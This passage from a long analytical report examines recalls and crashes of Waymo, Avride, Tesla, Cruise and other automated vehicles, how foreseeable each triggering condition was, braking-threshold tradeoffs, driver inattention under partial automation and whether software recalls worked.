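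Neither part was unreasonable alone, but the prediction change apparently exposed the lack of a requirement to prioritize waiting for a school bus over getting out of its way. Waymo updated its cars between 5 and 17 November 2025, and in December filed a recall covering 3,067 of them. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 illegal passes and asked Waymo to stop driving during school pick-up and drop-off times, according to an NHTSA email by Topka (2025), *School Bus Follow Up Austin*.

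The violations continued in Austin on 12 January 2026, when a Waymo car stopped for an oncoming school bus that was picking up children. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that six vehicles, including the Waymo car, passed the bus during that stop.

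This fault was different from the one Waymo had recalled. The car correctly stopped and stayed stopped until a remote assistant gave it the wrong answer. Remote assistance is a safeguard for when the software is uncertain, but here it led to the violation. The November update may have worked exactly as intended, yet the children boarding the bus were no better protected.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 cars to check whether a recall had worked. Most of the incidents that prompted it happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished the update, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). The Machine Record, a register of robot incidents, lists the query's number as RQ26006 in its entry *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

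The update therefore did not end the violations, but it may have made them less frequent. The period after the update covers a year, compared with three months before it, and more people were looking for violations in the later period. A proper comparison would require knowing how many stopped school buses Waymo cars encountered in each period.

### Closed freeway lanes and a flooded road

Waymo had similar trouble with freeway work zones. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software failed to recognise the construction zones, gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

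The recall, which Waymo decided on in June, covered 3,871 cars. The new software was meant to recognise work zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars out of planned closures. Every car had the update by 29 June.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury. California called the repeated incursions an "imminent hazard to public safety", because people and equipment are in these lanes, and banned Waymo from the state's freeways. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and issued another recall, covering 4,488 cars.

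This is stronger evidence of a failed fix than the school-bus record, because the June software was supposed to handle this same condition. Incidents fell only from 13 to 11, although the comparison is again rough without the number of closures the cars passed. By withdrawing from freeways, Waymo effectively conceded that it did not yet trust the software there. The withdrawal prevents its cars from entering closed freeway lanes for as long as it lasts.

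On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road in San Antonio with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the software detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed the car, but still drove it into the water. Waymo recalled 3,791 cars and, while it worked on a permanent remedy, kept them off fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. A month later it suspended service in Atlanta because of floods, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalling 3,900 Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Closed Construction Zones* (2026).

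### Avride's crashes in Texas

Avride is a smaller developer with just over 200 cars, some of which carry passengers for Uber in Dallas. Its cars still have an operator in the driver's seat. On 6 May 2026, NHTSA opened investigation PE26003 into 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin that caused property damage and one alleged minor injury.

Unlike the school-bus and freeway incidents, these were all collisions. Videos show Avride cars changing lanes into other vehicles, failing to slow for stopped or slow vehicles ahead, and hitting stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. NHTSA does not say how many of the 16 crashes were of each type. It says they may indicate "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence".

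An object that blocks only part of a lane leaves little room for error. If a skip sticks out 1 metre from the kerb into a 3.6-metre lane, a car 1.9 metres wide that is centred in the remaining space has 35 centimetres on each side. Software that misjudges the edge of the skip by half a metre could plan a path that hits it. A cautious design would stop or wait for the next lane to clear, but moving into that lane has its own risk. In April 2026, an Avride car in Austin came up behind a stationary work truck, tried to move left around it and hit a pickup in that lane, according to NHTSA's *Report 31101-14818*.

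In August, Avride filed a recall of 223 cars. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) concerns only sideways movements, such as merging or swerving into a neighbouring lane without leaving enough room for the vehicles in it. It does not address the crashes with stationary objects, so the public record contains no cause or remedy for them.

Avride says software it released between January and March 2026 resolved the lane-change problem, with the last cars receiving it on 27 April. The Austin crash also happened in April, and it is not clear whether the car already had the final version. Avride also acknowledges that these manoeuvres could begin with too little warning for the operator to prevent a collision, which makes even an attentive operator a weak safeguard against a sudden swerve. The company has since added a collision warning for operators, but NHTSA's investigation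 appears to still be open.

In its defence, Avride said its incidents had steadily declined relative to the distance its cars drove, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*.

### What a crash rate can show about one condition

Waymo makes a much stronger version of that argument. In September 2026 it said its cars were involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure Rivers cites. If this is roughly right, replacing human drivers with Waymo cars on the same roads would prevent far more serious crashes than all the incidents described above caused.

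Waymo calculates such a figure by counting the crashes above a certain severity and dividing by the miles its cars have driven without a human at the wheel. It compares the result with a human crash rate for the same areas, estimated from police reports and traffic data. The comparison is most reliable for serious crashes, because human drivers often don't report minor ones. Waymo deserves credit for publishing its mileage, since US law doesn't require it and most competitors don't publish theirs. But the company chooses the methods and does most of the analysis itself.

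Critics question the human benchmark because an average over all drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* describes two stricter standards, a driver who is always attentive and Koopman's "careful and competent" driver, who also adjusts to the surroundings. Waymo used an attentive driver as the benchmark in its account of the Santa Monica crash, but the 95% figure comes from a comparison with ordinary human driving, which is less useful for judging whether a particular crash was avoidable.

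Deaths are also too rare to show quickly whether automated vehicles are safer than human drivers. US drivers have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so even a fleet with no deaths would need to drive about 250 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) answers "We Don't Know", which is fair for deaths but too sceptical for less severe crashes, where there are far more data.

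Even a completely accurate overall crash rate is an average over many conditions. Suppose human drivers would have had 100 serious crashes over some distance, two of them with children who ran out from between stopped cars. If a robotaxi fleet had five serious crashes over the same distance, its rate would be 95% lower. But if all five involved such children, the fleet would be two and a half times as dangerous as human drivers in that condition. Nothing suggests that Waymo's record looks like this, but the overall rate is not enough to rule it out.

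The rate also excludes most of the incidents that led to Waymo's recalls. Hitting a chain at 5 mph doesn't count as a serious crash, and illegally passing a school bus without hitting anyone adds crash-free distance, which very slightly improves the company's record. Because the rate combines many months and software versions, it would barely change if a new release introduced a fault like the one from August 2025.

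As with Autopilot at emergency scenes, the data lack a count of how often the cars encountered the condition. In its 2024 investigation, NHTSA asked Waymo for its mileage and incidents by month and area, but not for encounters with gates or chains. Waymo could probably count many such encounters from its cars' recordings. A similar count for school buses would show whether the November 2025 update had reduced the violations at all. Even with a count, the collision risk can remain uncertain for a long time. If a fleet illegally passed 1,000 stopped school buses without hitting a child, the true risk could still be as high as 3 in 1,000 at 95% confidence.

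## Which of these conditions could have been foreseen

Even an accurate crash rate does not show whether a developer should have expected a particular condition. That depends on the evidence that existed before the crash, which comes in four grades, from strongest to weakest:

1. Written down: the developer or its supplier had recorded the condition, or the weakness it activates, in a manual, a design rule, a letter or a training course.
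2. Earlier crash: a previous crash or incident had shown the same condition.
3. Road knowledge: anyone familiar with the roads would expect it.
4. Unrecorded combination: the parts were familiar, but no known document had put them together.

Where a case fits several grades, the table gives the strongest.

| Case | Grade | Evidence before the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Williston, 2016: crossing lorry | Road knowledge | A common type of lorry crash; public research from 2011 had found the sensors weak |
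| Culver City, 2018, and later emergency scenes: stopped vehicle | Written down | Warning in Tesla's manual |
| Tempe, 2018: pedestrian away from a crosswalk | Written down | Uber trained its operators for jaywalkers |
| Mountain View, 2018: worn lines at a lane split | Written down | Tesla had told NHTSA that its steering was for clear lane markings |
| Delray Beach, 2019, and Fauquier County, 2023: crossing lorry | Written down | Tesla's 2016 answer to NHTSA, and the Williston crash |
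| Key Largo, 2019: end of a road, driver pressing the accelerator | Written down | The car's own message that it would not brake |
| Cruise, March 2023: slowing bus with its front section hidden | Unrecorded combination | Cruise modelled bending buses, but not this sequence |
| Cruise, August 2023: fire engine in the oncoming lane | Road knowledge | Routine in a dense city |
| Cruise, October 2023: pedestrian stranded between lanes | Road knowledge | People cross against signals |
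| Same crash: person hidden under the car as it pulls over | Unrecorded combination | Cruise had a stop rule for frontal impacts, but none for a misjudged one |
| Rimrock, 2023: low sun | Written down | Tesla had built a detector for impaired cameras in 2021 |
| Waymo, 2023: pickup towed backwards at an angle | Unrecorded combination | Towed vehicles are familiar, but this arrangement is not |
| Ford, 2024: stopped car on a highway at night | Written down | Ford's cruise control ignored stationary vehicles above a set speed |
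| Waymo, 2022–2024: gates and chains | Earlier crash | The first of 16 collisions, in December 2022 |
| Waymo, 2024: utility pole in an alley | Road knowledge | Alleys often have poles and no kerb |
| Xiaomi, 2025: barriers at motorway roadworks | Road knowledge | Roadworks regularly divert traffic |
| Zoox, 2025: person on the ground beside the car | Earlier crash | Cruise's 2023 recall |
| Waymo, 2025–2026: stopped school buses | Road knowledge | US drivers must stop for them |
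| Waymo, 2026: child between stopped cars near a school | Road knowledge | A standard warning to drivers |
| Waymo, 2026: closed freeway lanes | Road knowledge | Cones and closures are common |
| Waymo, 2026: flooded road | Road knowledge | Roads flood in heavy rain |
| Avride: stopped vehicles and partly blocked lanes | Road knowledge | Everyday city driving |

Only three of the 22 cases involve unrecorded combinations of conditions. Seven are in the strongest grade, and five of those involve Tesla, partly because investigations and lawsuits have made so many of Tesla's documents public. A robotaxi company may have recorded its own weaknesses just as clearly in documents that outsiders have never seen.

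The strongest grade concerns what the developer knew, which may differ greatly from what the driver knew. The Culver City driver had received a manual with his used Tesla but told investigators he had not read it, according to NTSB's *Factual Report of Investigation* (2019). Fortune (2019) reports that a salesman at a Tesla dealership had shown him how to use Autopilot. The manual's warnings are good evidence that Tesla foresaw the hazard, even though they did not protect this driver.

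### What the public lists contained

"Road knowledge" is the easiest grade to give too generously because it requires no supporting document. Public lists of triggering conditions can be used to check it, but only for crashes after January 2019, when the first edition of the SOTIF standard was published.

That edition has only a few examples. ISO (2019) notes that a rising sun in front of the car can affect a camera, rain and snow can affect radar, and a heavy woollen coat can affect ultrasonic sensors. It also lists construction sites and accident scenes for developers to consider. In one example, which is very close to the Rimrock crash, the afternoon sun blinds the camera and the system continues with restricted authority, "using radar and other sensors". Tesla began removing radar from its cars two years after that edition.

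The fullest public list comes from a study for NHTSA, *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020), which applied the 2019 edition to a generic Level 3 highway system. The study identified 81 possible triggering events, 59 involving the technology and 22 involving the driver. An appendix lists about 200 circumstances, such as road types, weather and other people's behaviour, many of them taken from the codes in US crash databases. Circumstances that already had a code had presumably occurred often enough in human driving to need one.

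Some of the 81 events closely resemble documented crashes. In one, the software mistakes a branching lane for a continuation of its own lane, as happened at Mountain View. In another, it tracks a lorry's cab but not its trailer. Becker and colleagues published after the Mountain View and Florida crashes and may have had them in mind, so these entries are not evidence of what Tesla could have known at the time.

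A third entry, from more than three years before the Ford crash in Philadelphia, was that when two vehicles are close together and one changes lanes, the software may wrongly delete the track of the one that stays. This may have happened in Philadelphia when the Hyundai Genesis swerved away, but nobody knows whether the Ford had been tracking the stopped car. The study covered only steering within and between lanes, not braking, so a developer could not have relied on it for a complete analysis of stopped vehicles.

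The list of circumstances is more widely applicable. The table compares it with conditions from crashes and incidents after November 2020.

| Condition | Closest entries in the 2020 list | What the list lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Low sun at a crash scene (Rimrock) | Bright sunlight; recent crash nearby; person working in the road | The combination |
| Stopped car at night (Ford) | Disabled vehicle; darkness, with or without street lighting | The combination, at high speed |
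| Child near a school (Waymo) | Pedestrian darting out; school zone; view blocked by a vehicle | The combination |
| Pickup towed backwards (Waymo) | Towed vehicle | Its angle and turned wheels |
| Pole in an alley (Waymo) | Telephone pole at the road's edge | A pole within the road's boundaries |
| Flooded road (Waymo) | Surface under water | Depth |
| Person under the car (Cruise) | Person lying in the road | Contact with the car |
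| Bus with its front hidden (Cruise) | Bus; jackknifing vehicle | The sequence |
| Flashing emergency lights | None | The condition itself |

The list includes most of the individual circumstances, in about as much detail as a police officer would record, but almost nothing on how they combine or in what order they occur. This supports grading the pole, the flood and the child as "road knowledge" and treating the bus and the towed pickup as harder cases.

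Becker and colleagues found that the standard did not specify how detailed the description of a triggering event should be, which affects any judgement about foreseeability. ISO's woollen coat is specific, but an engineer could also have written "soft material". Any triggering event can be called foreseeable if it is described broadly enough, for example as poor visibility, and unforeseeable if it is described in enough detail, for example as a particular Toyota in front of the setting sun at Rimrock.

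A reasonable compromise is the broadest description from which an engineer can still work out what to change. "A person on the ground close to the car" is specific enough because it implies that the car should stay still, but "an articulated bus" is not, because an engineer couldn't work out from it that a hidden front section could be the problem.

Developers also had little guidance on finding conditions missing from the lists. *An Ontology-based Method to Identify Triggering Conditions for Perception Insufficiency* (2022) criticises the standard for lacking specific approaches to the analysis. In 2025, Wan still found no mature method for identifying triggering conditions systematically (*Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance*).

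### The hindsight objection

A developer could object that these grades are unfair because their author already knows which conditions led to crashes. Before a crash, each condition is one of thousands that could cause one. Most of the 81 events in the NHTSA study, such as a film of water on the radar or skid marks that the software mistakes for lane lines, match none of the crashes described here. An engineer in 2020 could not have known which events would lead to crashes.

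Psychologists have good evidence that knowing an outcome distorts judgements of how foreseeable it was. Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, gave people accounts of events such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas. Those told that a particular outcome had happened rated that outcome as having been more likely than people who had not been told did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know.

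Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, found a similar effect on judgements of blame. They asked some participants whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and 24% said yes. Others learned that the city had not taken the precaution and a flood had followed, and 57% of them found the city negligent. Warning participants about hindsight did not remove the effect.

These were laboratory studies with imagined or distant events, and the size of the effect varies. Guilbault and colleagues (2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations, which is modest but large enough to change a close decision. The objection is therefore serious for the "road knowledge" cases, where the grade depends mostly on judgement, but much less so for a warning that a developer printed in its own manual before the crash.

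### A test using only earlier documents

A fairer test would have four steps:

1. Collect only documents dated before the crash, including the developer's own.
2. Describe the condition at the broadest level that still tells an engineer what to change.
3. Check whether any document names it, and how many other conditions the same document names.
4. Where possible, give the documents to engineers who have not heard of the crash and ask them which conditions they would address first.

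The third step accounts for the thousands of candidate conditions. A report about one condition is strong evidence that a developer should have acted on that condition in particular, while a single entry in a list of 200 is weak evidence. The fourth step removes hindsight altogether, but it requires engineers who have never heard of the Tempe crash, and they would be hard to find.

The Delray Beach crash involved a crossing vehicle, a condition that was clearly foreseeable. During the Williston inquiry in 2016, Tesla told NHTSA that its emergency braking was for vehicles "moving in the same general direction" as the car. NHTSA's track tests with a crossing dummy vehicle and the NTSB's report on the Williston crash followed in 2017. All these documents predate the Delray Beach crash by more than a year, and crossing vehicles were a central concern in them. If Tesla replied that it had since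 changed its sensors and software and expected them to handle crossing vehicles, it would be confirming that it had foreseen the condition.

The same letter does not count as evidence for Williston, because Tesla wrote it after that crash. It describes an earlier design decision but does not show whether anyone at Tesla considered crossing lorries when making that decision.

It is hard to judge whether the Cruise dragging could have been foreseen. Koopman's analysis and Cruise's own recall describe the hazard most clearly, but both came afterwards, so they cannot show that it was foreseeable. The NHTSA study's 2020 list includes people crossing improperly and people lying in the road, among about 200 other circumstances. Cruise had also specified an emergency stop after frontal collisions with people. Neither includes the case of a person under the car whom the software places beside it.

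The documents do not show that Cruise should have foreseen the condition at that level of detail. They come closer to showing that it should have foreseen the broader problem. If a rule depends on where the car hit someone, an engineer could have asked what happens when the car gets the location wrong, without imagining a second car throwing a pedestrian into the lane. A careful reader would plausibly have asked this in 2023, but the public documents cannot prove it.

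The complexity of the remedy also matters. If only an elaborate change would have helped, it is fair to demand strong evidence that the developer could have foreseen the exact sequence of events. Keeping the car still after any collision with something that might be a person is simple and covers many sequences, so Cruise needed much less foresight to adopt it.

This test's main weakness is that it favours developers who write little down or disclose little. Whether a condition could have been foreseen is also a separate question from whether the car could have avoided the crash. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* addresses the second question, using a model driver to set boundaries for preventable collisions. A developer can have years of warning about a condition and still have a crash that no driver could have avoided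 in the final seconds.

### One condition or several at once

Individual conditions are much easier to foresee than their combinations. Twenty conditions form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. Two hundred, about as many as in the NHTSA study's appendix, form 19,900 pairs and more than 1.3 million triples. Many of these combinations are impossible, such as bright sunlight on an unlit road at night, but far too many remain for engineers to discuss one by one.

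ISO noted in the 2019 edition that a potential scenario can be a theoretical combination of scenarios already observed. Published analyses often start with single conditions. In *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2023) studied a robot with four lidars approaching a stationary object. They added heavy snow, fog or rain one at a time so that they could identify the cause of any hazard. This is sensible for a first pass, but it would miss a hazard that needs two conditions. If the Mountain View error required worn paint, a lane split and bright sun together, testing each alone would not have revealed it.

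However, the large number of combinations is a weaker excuse than it seems, because a single test can cover many pairs. Each test scenario sets all 20 conditions as present or absent, so it tests one setting of each of the 190 pairs. Eight well-chosen scenarios can cover every pair in all four settings (both present, both absent, or only one of them present), if the conditions can occur together. Covering the triples takes dozens of scenarios rather than thousands. If a test fails, engineers can remove conditions one by one to find the cause.

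This method only works for conditions on the list, and it does not capture timing. The Cruise bus crash depended on the order of events, so a test that included a bus, an obstruction and braking might still not reproduce it.

Recorded driving can reveal conditions that nobody listed. Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, asked experts what makes lidar software miss objects and built a statistical model from their answers. They then searched the recordings for scenes that did not fit the model, so that the experts could look for additional causes. One example scene shows cars loaded on a trailer, fairly similar to Waymo's towed pickup. The method works only if the scene appears in the recordings and an expert recognises what is unusual about it.

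ISO warned in 2019 that even a triggering event the fleet very seldom encounters can be unacceptable if it is likely to make a car behave dangerously. Its example is a structure that always makes a car brake excessively. The towed pickup that two Waymo cars hit in Phoenix fits this warning.

### Conditions that crash statistics point to

Crash statistics could help developers decide which conditions to test first. In *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) compared each of 548 automated vehicle crashes in California with five crashes of human-driven vehicles that happened at the same or a similar place, on the same day of the week and at a similar time.

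| Condition | Odds ratio, automated against human crashes | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dawn or dusk | 5.25 | 2.55 to 10.79 |
| Turning | 1.99 | 1.42 to 2.78 |
| Rain | 0.34 | 0.20 to 0.58 |

Abdel-Aty and Ding interpret the first figure as evidence of a higher risk for automated vehicles at dawn and dusk, perhaps because their sensors adapt poorly to changing light. The data do not establish a higher risk, because the study compares crashes with other crashes and not with the distance driven in each condition.

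Suppose that over the same distance, human drivers have 95 crashes in daylight and 5 at dusk, while an automated fleet has 19 in daylight and 5 at dusk. The odds ratio for dusk is (5/19) ÷ (5/95), or 5, even though the fleet is as safe as the human drivers at dusk. The ratio is high because the fleet is much safer in daylight.

The unmatched figures show the opposite pattern. Dawn and dusk account for 3.5% of the automated-vehicle crashes and 4.9% of the human-driven ones, while rain accounts for 11% of the automated-vehicle crashes and 5% of the human-driven ones. These figures also include Level 2 cars, which may explain some of the reversal. Matching by time of day also removes much of the difference between day and dusk, so the dusk estimate may depend on relatively few crashes.

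Another problem is that the wider data include crashes in which a human was driving the automated vehicle. Of the 67 cases where an automated vehicle hit another vehicle from behind, 72% happened in manual mode. Those crashes provide no evidence of the software's weaknesses. The finding on dawn and dusk is still a good reason to test in changing light, but it is weak evidence that a developer should have known of a particular danger.

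A newer study by He, Xia and Dai (2025), *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles*, examined the severity of automated-vehicle crashes in California, emergency braking by driverless taxis in China, and a survey of how road users perceive risk. The risk factors they found include weekdays, roads with several lanes, central medians and adverse environments. The study has a related limitation, because the severity of crashes that have already happened does not show how likely they were, and emergency braking may be the correct response to someone else's mistake.

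## Why known conditions kept causing crashes

Developers had some reason to expect the triggering condition in 19 of the 22 cases graded above. There are at least eight explanations for why the crashes still happened, and none fits every case.

| Explanation | Case that supports it | Case against it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer counted the human driver as the safeguard | Culver City: Tesla's manual left stopped vehicles to the driver | Waymo's robotaxis, which do not rely on a driver, hit 16 gates and chains |
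| The developer suppressed braking to avoid false positives | Tempe: Uber's software waited one second before braking | Cruise's bus collision: the software mispredicted the bus and suppressed nothing |
| Requirements covered certain classes of object, with no safe default for the rest | Anhui: Xiaomi's emergency braking did not cover barriers | San Francisco, October 2023: Cruise treated unidentified objects as possible people, and the car still dragged a woman |
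| Drivers could use the system outside its design domain | Delray Beach: Autopilot worked on a road with crossing traffic | All 16 emergency-scene crashes happened on the kind of road Tesla recommended |
| Tests stopped below real speeds | Philadelphia: the Ford was going far faster than any test it had passed | Culver City: the Tesla was going only 21 mph when it began to speed up towards the fire engine |
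| The fix suited one incident instead of its class | Waymo's school-bus update: a remote assistant's mistake then led to the same violation | Waymo's June 2026 update was for freeway work zones in general, and its cars still entered closed lanes |
| Field data missed or mislabelled crashes | San Antonio: Ford learned of the crash from an online forum | Delray Beach: Tesla knew all about the Williston crash |
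| The developer changed the hardware without a fresh analysis | Rimrock: Tesla had begun removing radar two years earlier | Culver City: the car had the same generation of hardware as the one at Williston |

Several of these explanations can apply to one crash. The evidence for gaps in field data is strong, even at Tesla, whose cars automatically report far more crashes than other makers' cars. According to NHTSA, Tesla mostly receives this data only when a crash sets off an airbag, a seat-belt pretensioner or the bonnet mechanism that protects pedestrians. The car also needs a mobile signal and an undamaged antenna to send the data. Airbags deployed in only 18% of the crashes US police recorded in 2021. Tesla is therefore least likely to learn of minor crashes, which could reveal a weakness before it causes a fatal one.

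The evidence on hardware changes is weaker. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), which closed the agency's inquiry into needless braking by Teslas, found that some of the pattern in complaints and field data matched the switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. So the switch seems to have changed how the cars behaved. It is not publicly known how thoroughly Tesla analysed the effects beforehand, so the claim that it made the switch without a fresh analysis remains a suspicion.

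### What a stricter threshold costs

Developers have a good reason to hold back braking, because real hazards are rare. The following numbers are made up for illustration.

Suppose a car's radar detects 20 stationary objects an hour, nearly all of them signs, bridges and barriers. Once every 10,000 hours, the car comes up behind a stopped car in its lane. In that time, the radar detects 200,000 stationary objects. If the software mistakes 1 in 100,000 of the harmless ones for a stopped car, it brakes needlessly about twice for each real stopped car. About two-thirds of its braking would then be needless, even though it almost never misjudges a harmless object.

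A stricter threshold removes these false alarms but misses more stopped cars. Suppose the software scores each return by how much it resembles a stopped car, and the automated car brakes when the score exceeds the threshold. Scores for each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 for harmless objects and 6 for stopped cars. A million such automated cars, each driven 300 hours a year, would together meet 30,000 stopped cars annually.

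| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Needless brakings a year | Stopped cars missed a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 | 1 in 10,000 | 600,000 | 340 (1%) |
| 4.3 | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 | 1,200 (4%) |
| 4.8 | 1 in 1 million | 6,000 | 3,200 (11%) |
| 5.2 | 1 in 10 million | 600 | 6,400 (21%) |

Lowering the false-alarm rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 prevents about 600 unnecessary braking events for each additional car missed, which may be a worthwhile tradeoff. Lowering it from 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million prevents fewer than two for each additional car missed.

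Whether that last step makes sense depends on the driver. It adds 3,200 missed cars a year, which means 32 more crashes if drivers brake in time for 99% of them and 640 if they do for only 80%. A developer who overestimates how often drivers brake in time will also set the threshold too high, so the first two explanations in the list reinforce each other.

The choice also depends on how much harm needless braking does. In the Tesla inquiry, NHTSA counted about 25,900 reports and identified no collisions. The cars typically slowed by 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds, and drivers usually overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator. If the reports were a representative sample of needless braking events, fewer than about 1 in 8,600 such events would lead to a collision, at 95% confidence.

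The Tesla reports suggest that an occasional needless slowdown under cruise control does little harm, though this would not apply to a car that slowed for every bridge. The reports also do not show that a full emergency stop on a motorway is equally harmless. They are most relevant to the speed cut-off in Ford's cruise control. Ford told the NTSB that it balanced the risk of needless slowing in the same way as the rest of the industry.

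Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while better sensing can reduce both. If stopped cars scored 7 on average instead of 6, the strictest threshold in the table would miss 4% of them. The original system missed about as few, but with a hundred times as many false alarms.

### How attention falls under partial automation

The driver is a weaker safeguard than developers have assumed. In on-road studies that the NTSB reviewed, drivers spent more time on phones and screens, and looked away from the road for longer, when using partial automation than when driving manually. Drivers of a later system, which could steer for longer without interruption, did this considerably more than drivers of an earlier system from the same manufacturer. As a system improves, drivers may therefore have to intervene less often but be less ready when they do.

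Drivers also ignore basic instructions. In one study of a system that required hands on the wheel, drivers received a hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average, or about once every three minutes at 65 mph.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety surveyed owners of partly automated cars from three manufacturers. Owners of all three makes thought it safer to do other things with the system on than while driving manually. The share who were comfortable treating their car as self-driving ranged from 12% to 52%, depending on the manufacturer. Differences that large suggest that design and marketing influence how people supervise a car, although the manufacturers' customers may also differ.

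Other research cited in the NTSB's report found that even drivers who see a hazard can fail to act because they expect the car to respond.

The same institute compared Nissan and BMW models that had partial automation with the same or similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features, such as emergency braking. Partial automation did not lower the crash rate, so the comparison showed no safety benefit to offset the risk of inattentive drivers. The cars were from model years 2013 to 2019, and newer systems may do better.

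Driver monitoring can briefly bring a driver's eyes back to the road or hands back to the wheel, but the evidence that it keeps drivers attentive is poor. The drivers in the Autopilot crashes that NHTSA analysed had met Tesla's monitoring criteria, and the last alert before the San Antonio crash did not keep the Ford driver's eyes on the road.

A monitoring method can conflict with the rest of the design. Tesla's software checked for hands by measuring force on the steering wheel, but Autopilot stopped steering if the driver turned the wheel too firmly. In 55 crashes, drivers seem to have cancelled the steering without realising it, while the cruise control kept the car moving. In 43 of them, the crash came less than five seconds later. The competing systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed steering by themselves.

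The NTSB also cites research on systems that let the driver and the car steer together. These systems center the car in its lane less precisely, and drivers stay more engaged, partly because they can feel that the steering is imperfect. Only systems that require hands on the wheel have this benefit.

Evidence that any kind of monitoring reduces crashes is harder to find. Safety ratings test whether a camera detects a distracted driver, but they do not show whether the driver then brakes for a stopped car.

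### Why listing a condition does not control it

Listing low sun as a hazard does not change how a car drives. Someone has to be responsible for that hazard and have the authority to hold back a release. That person needs a measured limit, such as the distance at which the car can still recognise a stopped vehicle against the sun. The car needs a response for when it reaches the limit, and the developer has to check in the field that the response works.

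Sun glare on Tesla's camera-only cars is an example of a known condition that can still cause crashes. Tesla introduced a detector for impaired cameras in 2021, so someone was working on the problem. The public record does not show whether that person or team could have stopped a release.

It is also unclear whether Tesla had measured its system's detection range. In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA asked for the greatest distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and told Tesla what to provide if no such figures exist. Without them, nobody can calculate how fast a car can travel and still stop within that range.

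NHTSA also asked Tesla to define "regressions", a measure that appears often in the company's internal documents. In software engineering, a regression is something that worked in an earlier version and fails in a new one. If Tesla uses the word that way, a release could have no regressions and still perform badly in low sun if the previous version performed just as badly.

The failure is clearest in the warnings, which came too late or not at all in the crashes NHTSA reviewed. The July letter includes a category for "Non-Driver Facing" alerts, which suggests that the car may record some problems without warning the driver.

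The field check was also weak, because Tesla could not consistently identify the relevant crashes. This is probably partly why the late warnings persisted for three years before Tesla began revising the detector.

### Recalls, crash reports, approval rules and hazard analysis

Recalls by software update reach cars quickly. Tesla's Autopilot update reached nearly all the affected cars within about a year, according to NHTSA. Whether the recall worked is much less certain. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) divides the 20 crashes of updated cars into nine frontal collisions, six losses of control on slippery roads and five in which the driver accidentally cancelled Autopilot's steering. NHTSA had found the same three types of crash before the recall.

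Twenty crashes do not prove that the remedy failed, because it may have prevented many others. To find out whether it had, NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the remedy, and for any prediction of how many crashes it would prevent. No answer appears to be public. Philip Koopman told Fortune (2024) that he "struggled to believe" much analysis had shown that the changes would improve safety.

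Software remedies can also change after the recall. Tesla's remedy included extra driver monitoring after a driver activates Autopilot, and the company later changed how sensitive that monitoring was. The change may have been an improvement, but a regulator that accepts a software remedy has to keep checking that the remedy is still in place.

The decline in reports of needless braking is the best evidence that updates can reduce a problem. Tesla released two updates aimed at needless braking in early 2022. NHTSA had received 314 complaints by the time it opened the inquiry that February, but it counted only 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The updates probably helped, although complaints had also risen with news coverage and may have fallen as interest faded.

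NHTSA also closed an inquiry into Tesla's "Actually Smart Summon", which lets an owner call the car across a car park. Updates had improved its detection of obstacles and blocked cameras, and its response to moving gates, according to heise's *Tesla's remote control function*. Waymo's repeated recalls, however, are evidence that updates don't always fix a known problem.

Mandatory crash reports have helped regulators find problems. For example, they prompted NHTSA's inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving in poor visibility. But there seems to be no evidence that reporting itself has made crashes less likely to recur, and such an effect would be hard to measure because better reporting raises the number of recorded crashes.

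The reports are also limited by the data the car records. In 2024 NHTSA extended the period that crash recorders must cover from 5 to 20 seconds, but it did not require them to store anything about automation. In 2025 it dropped a plan to add that requirement. The NTSB points out that European recorders must already store the status of safety systems, which in practice includes automatic steering.

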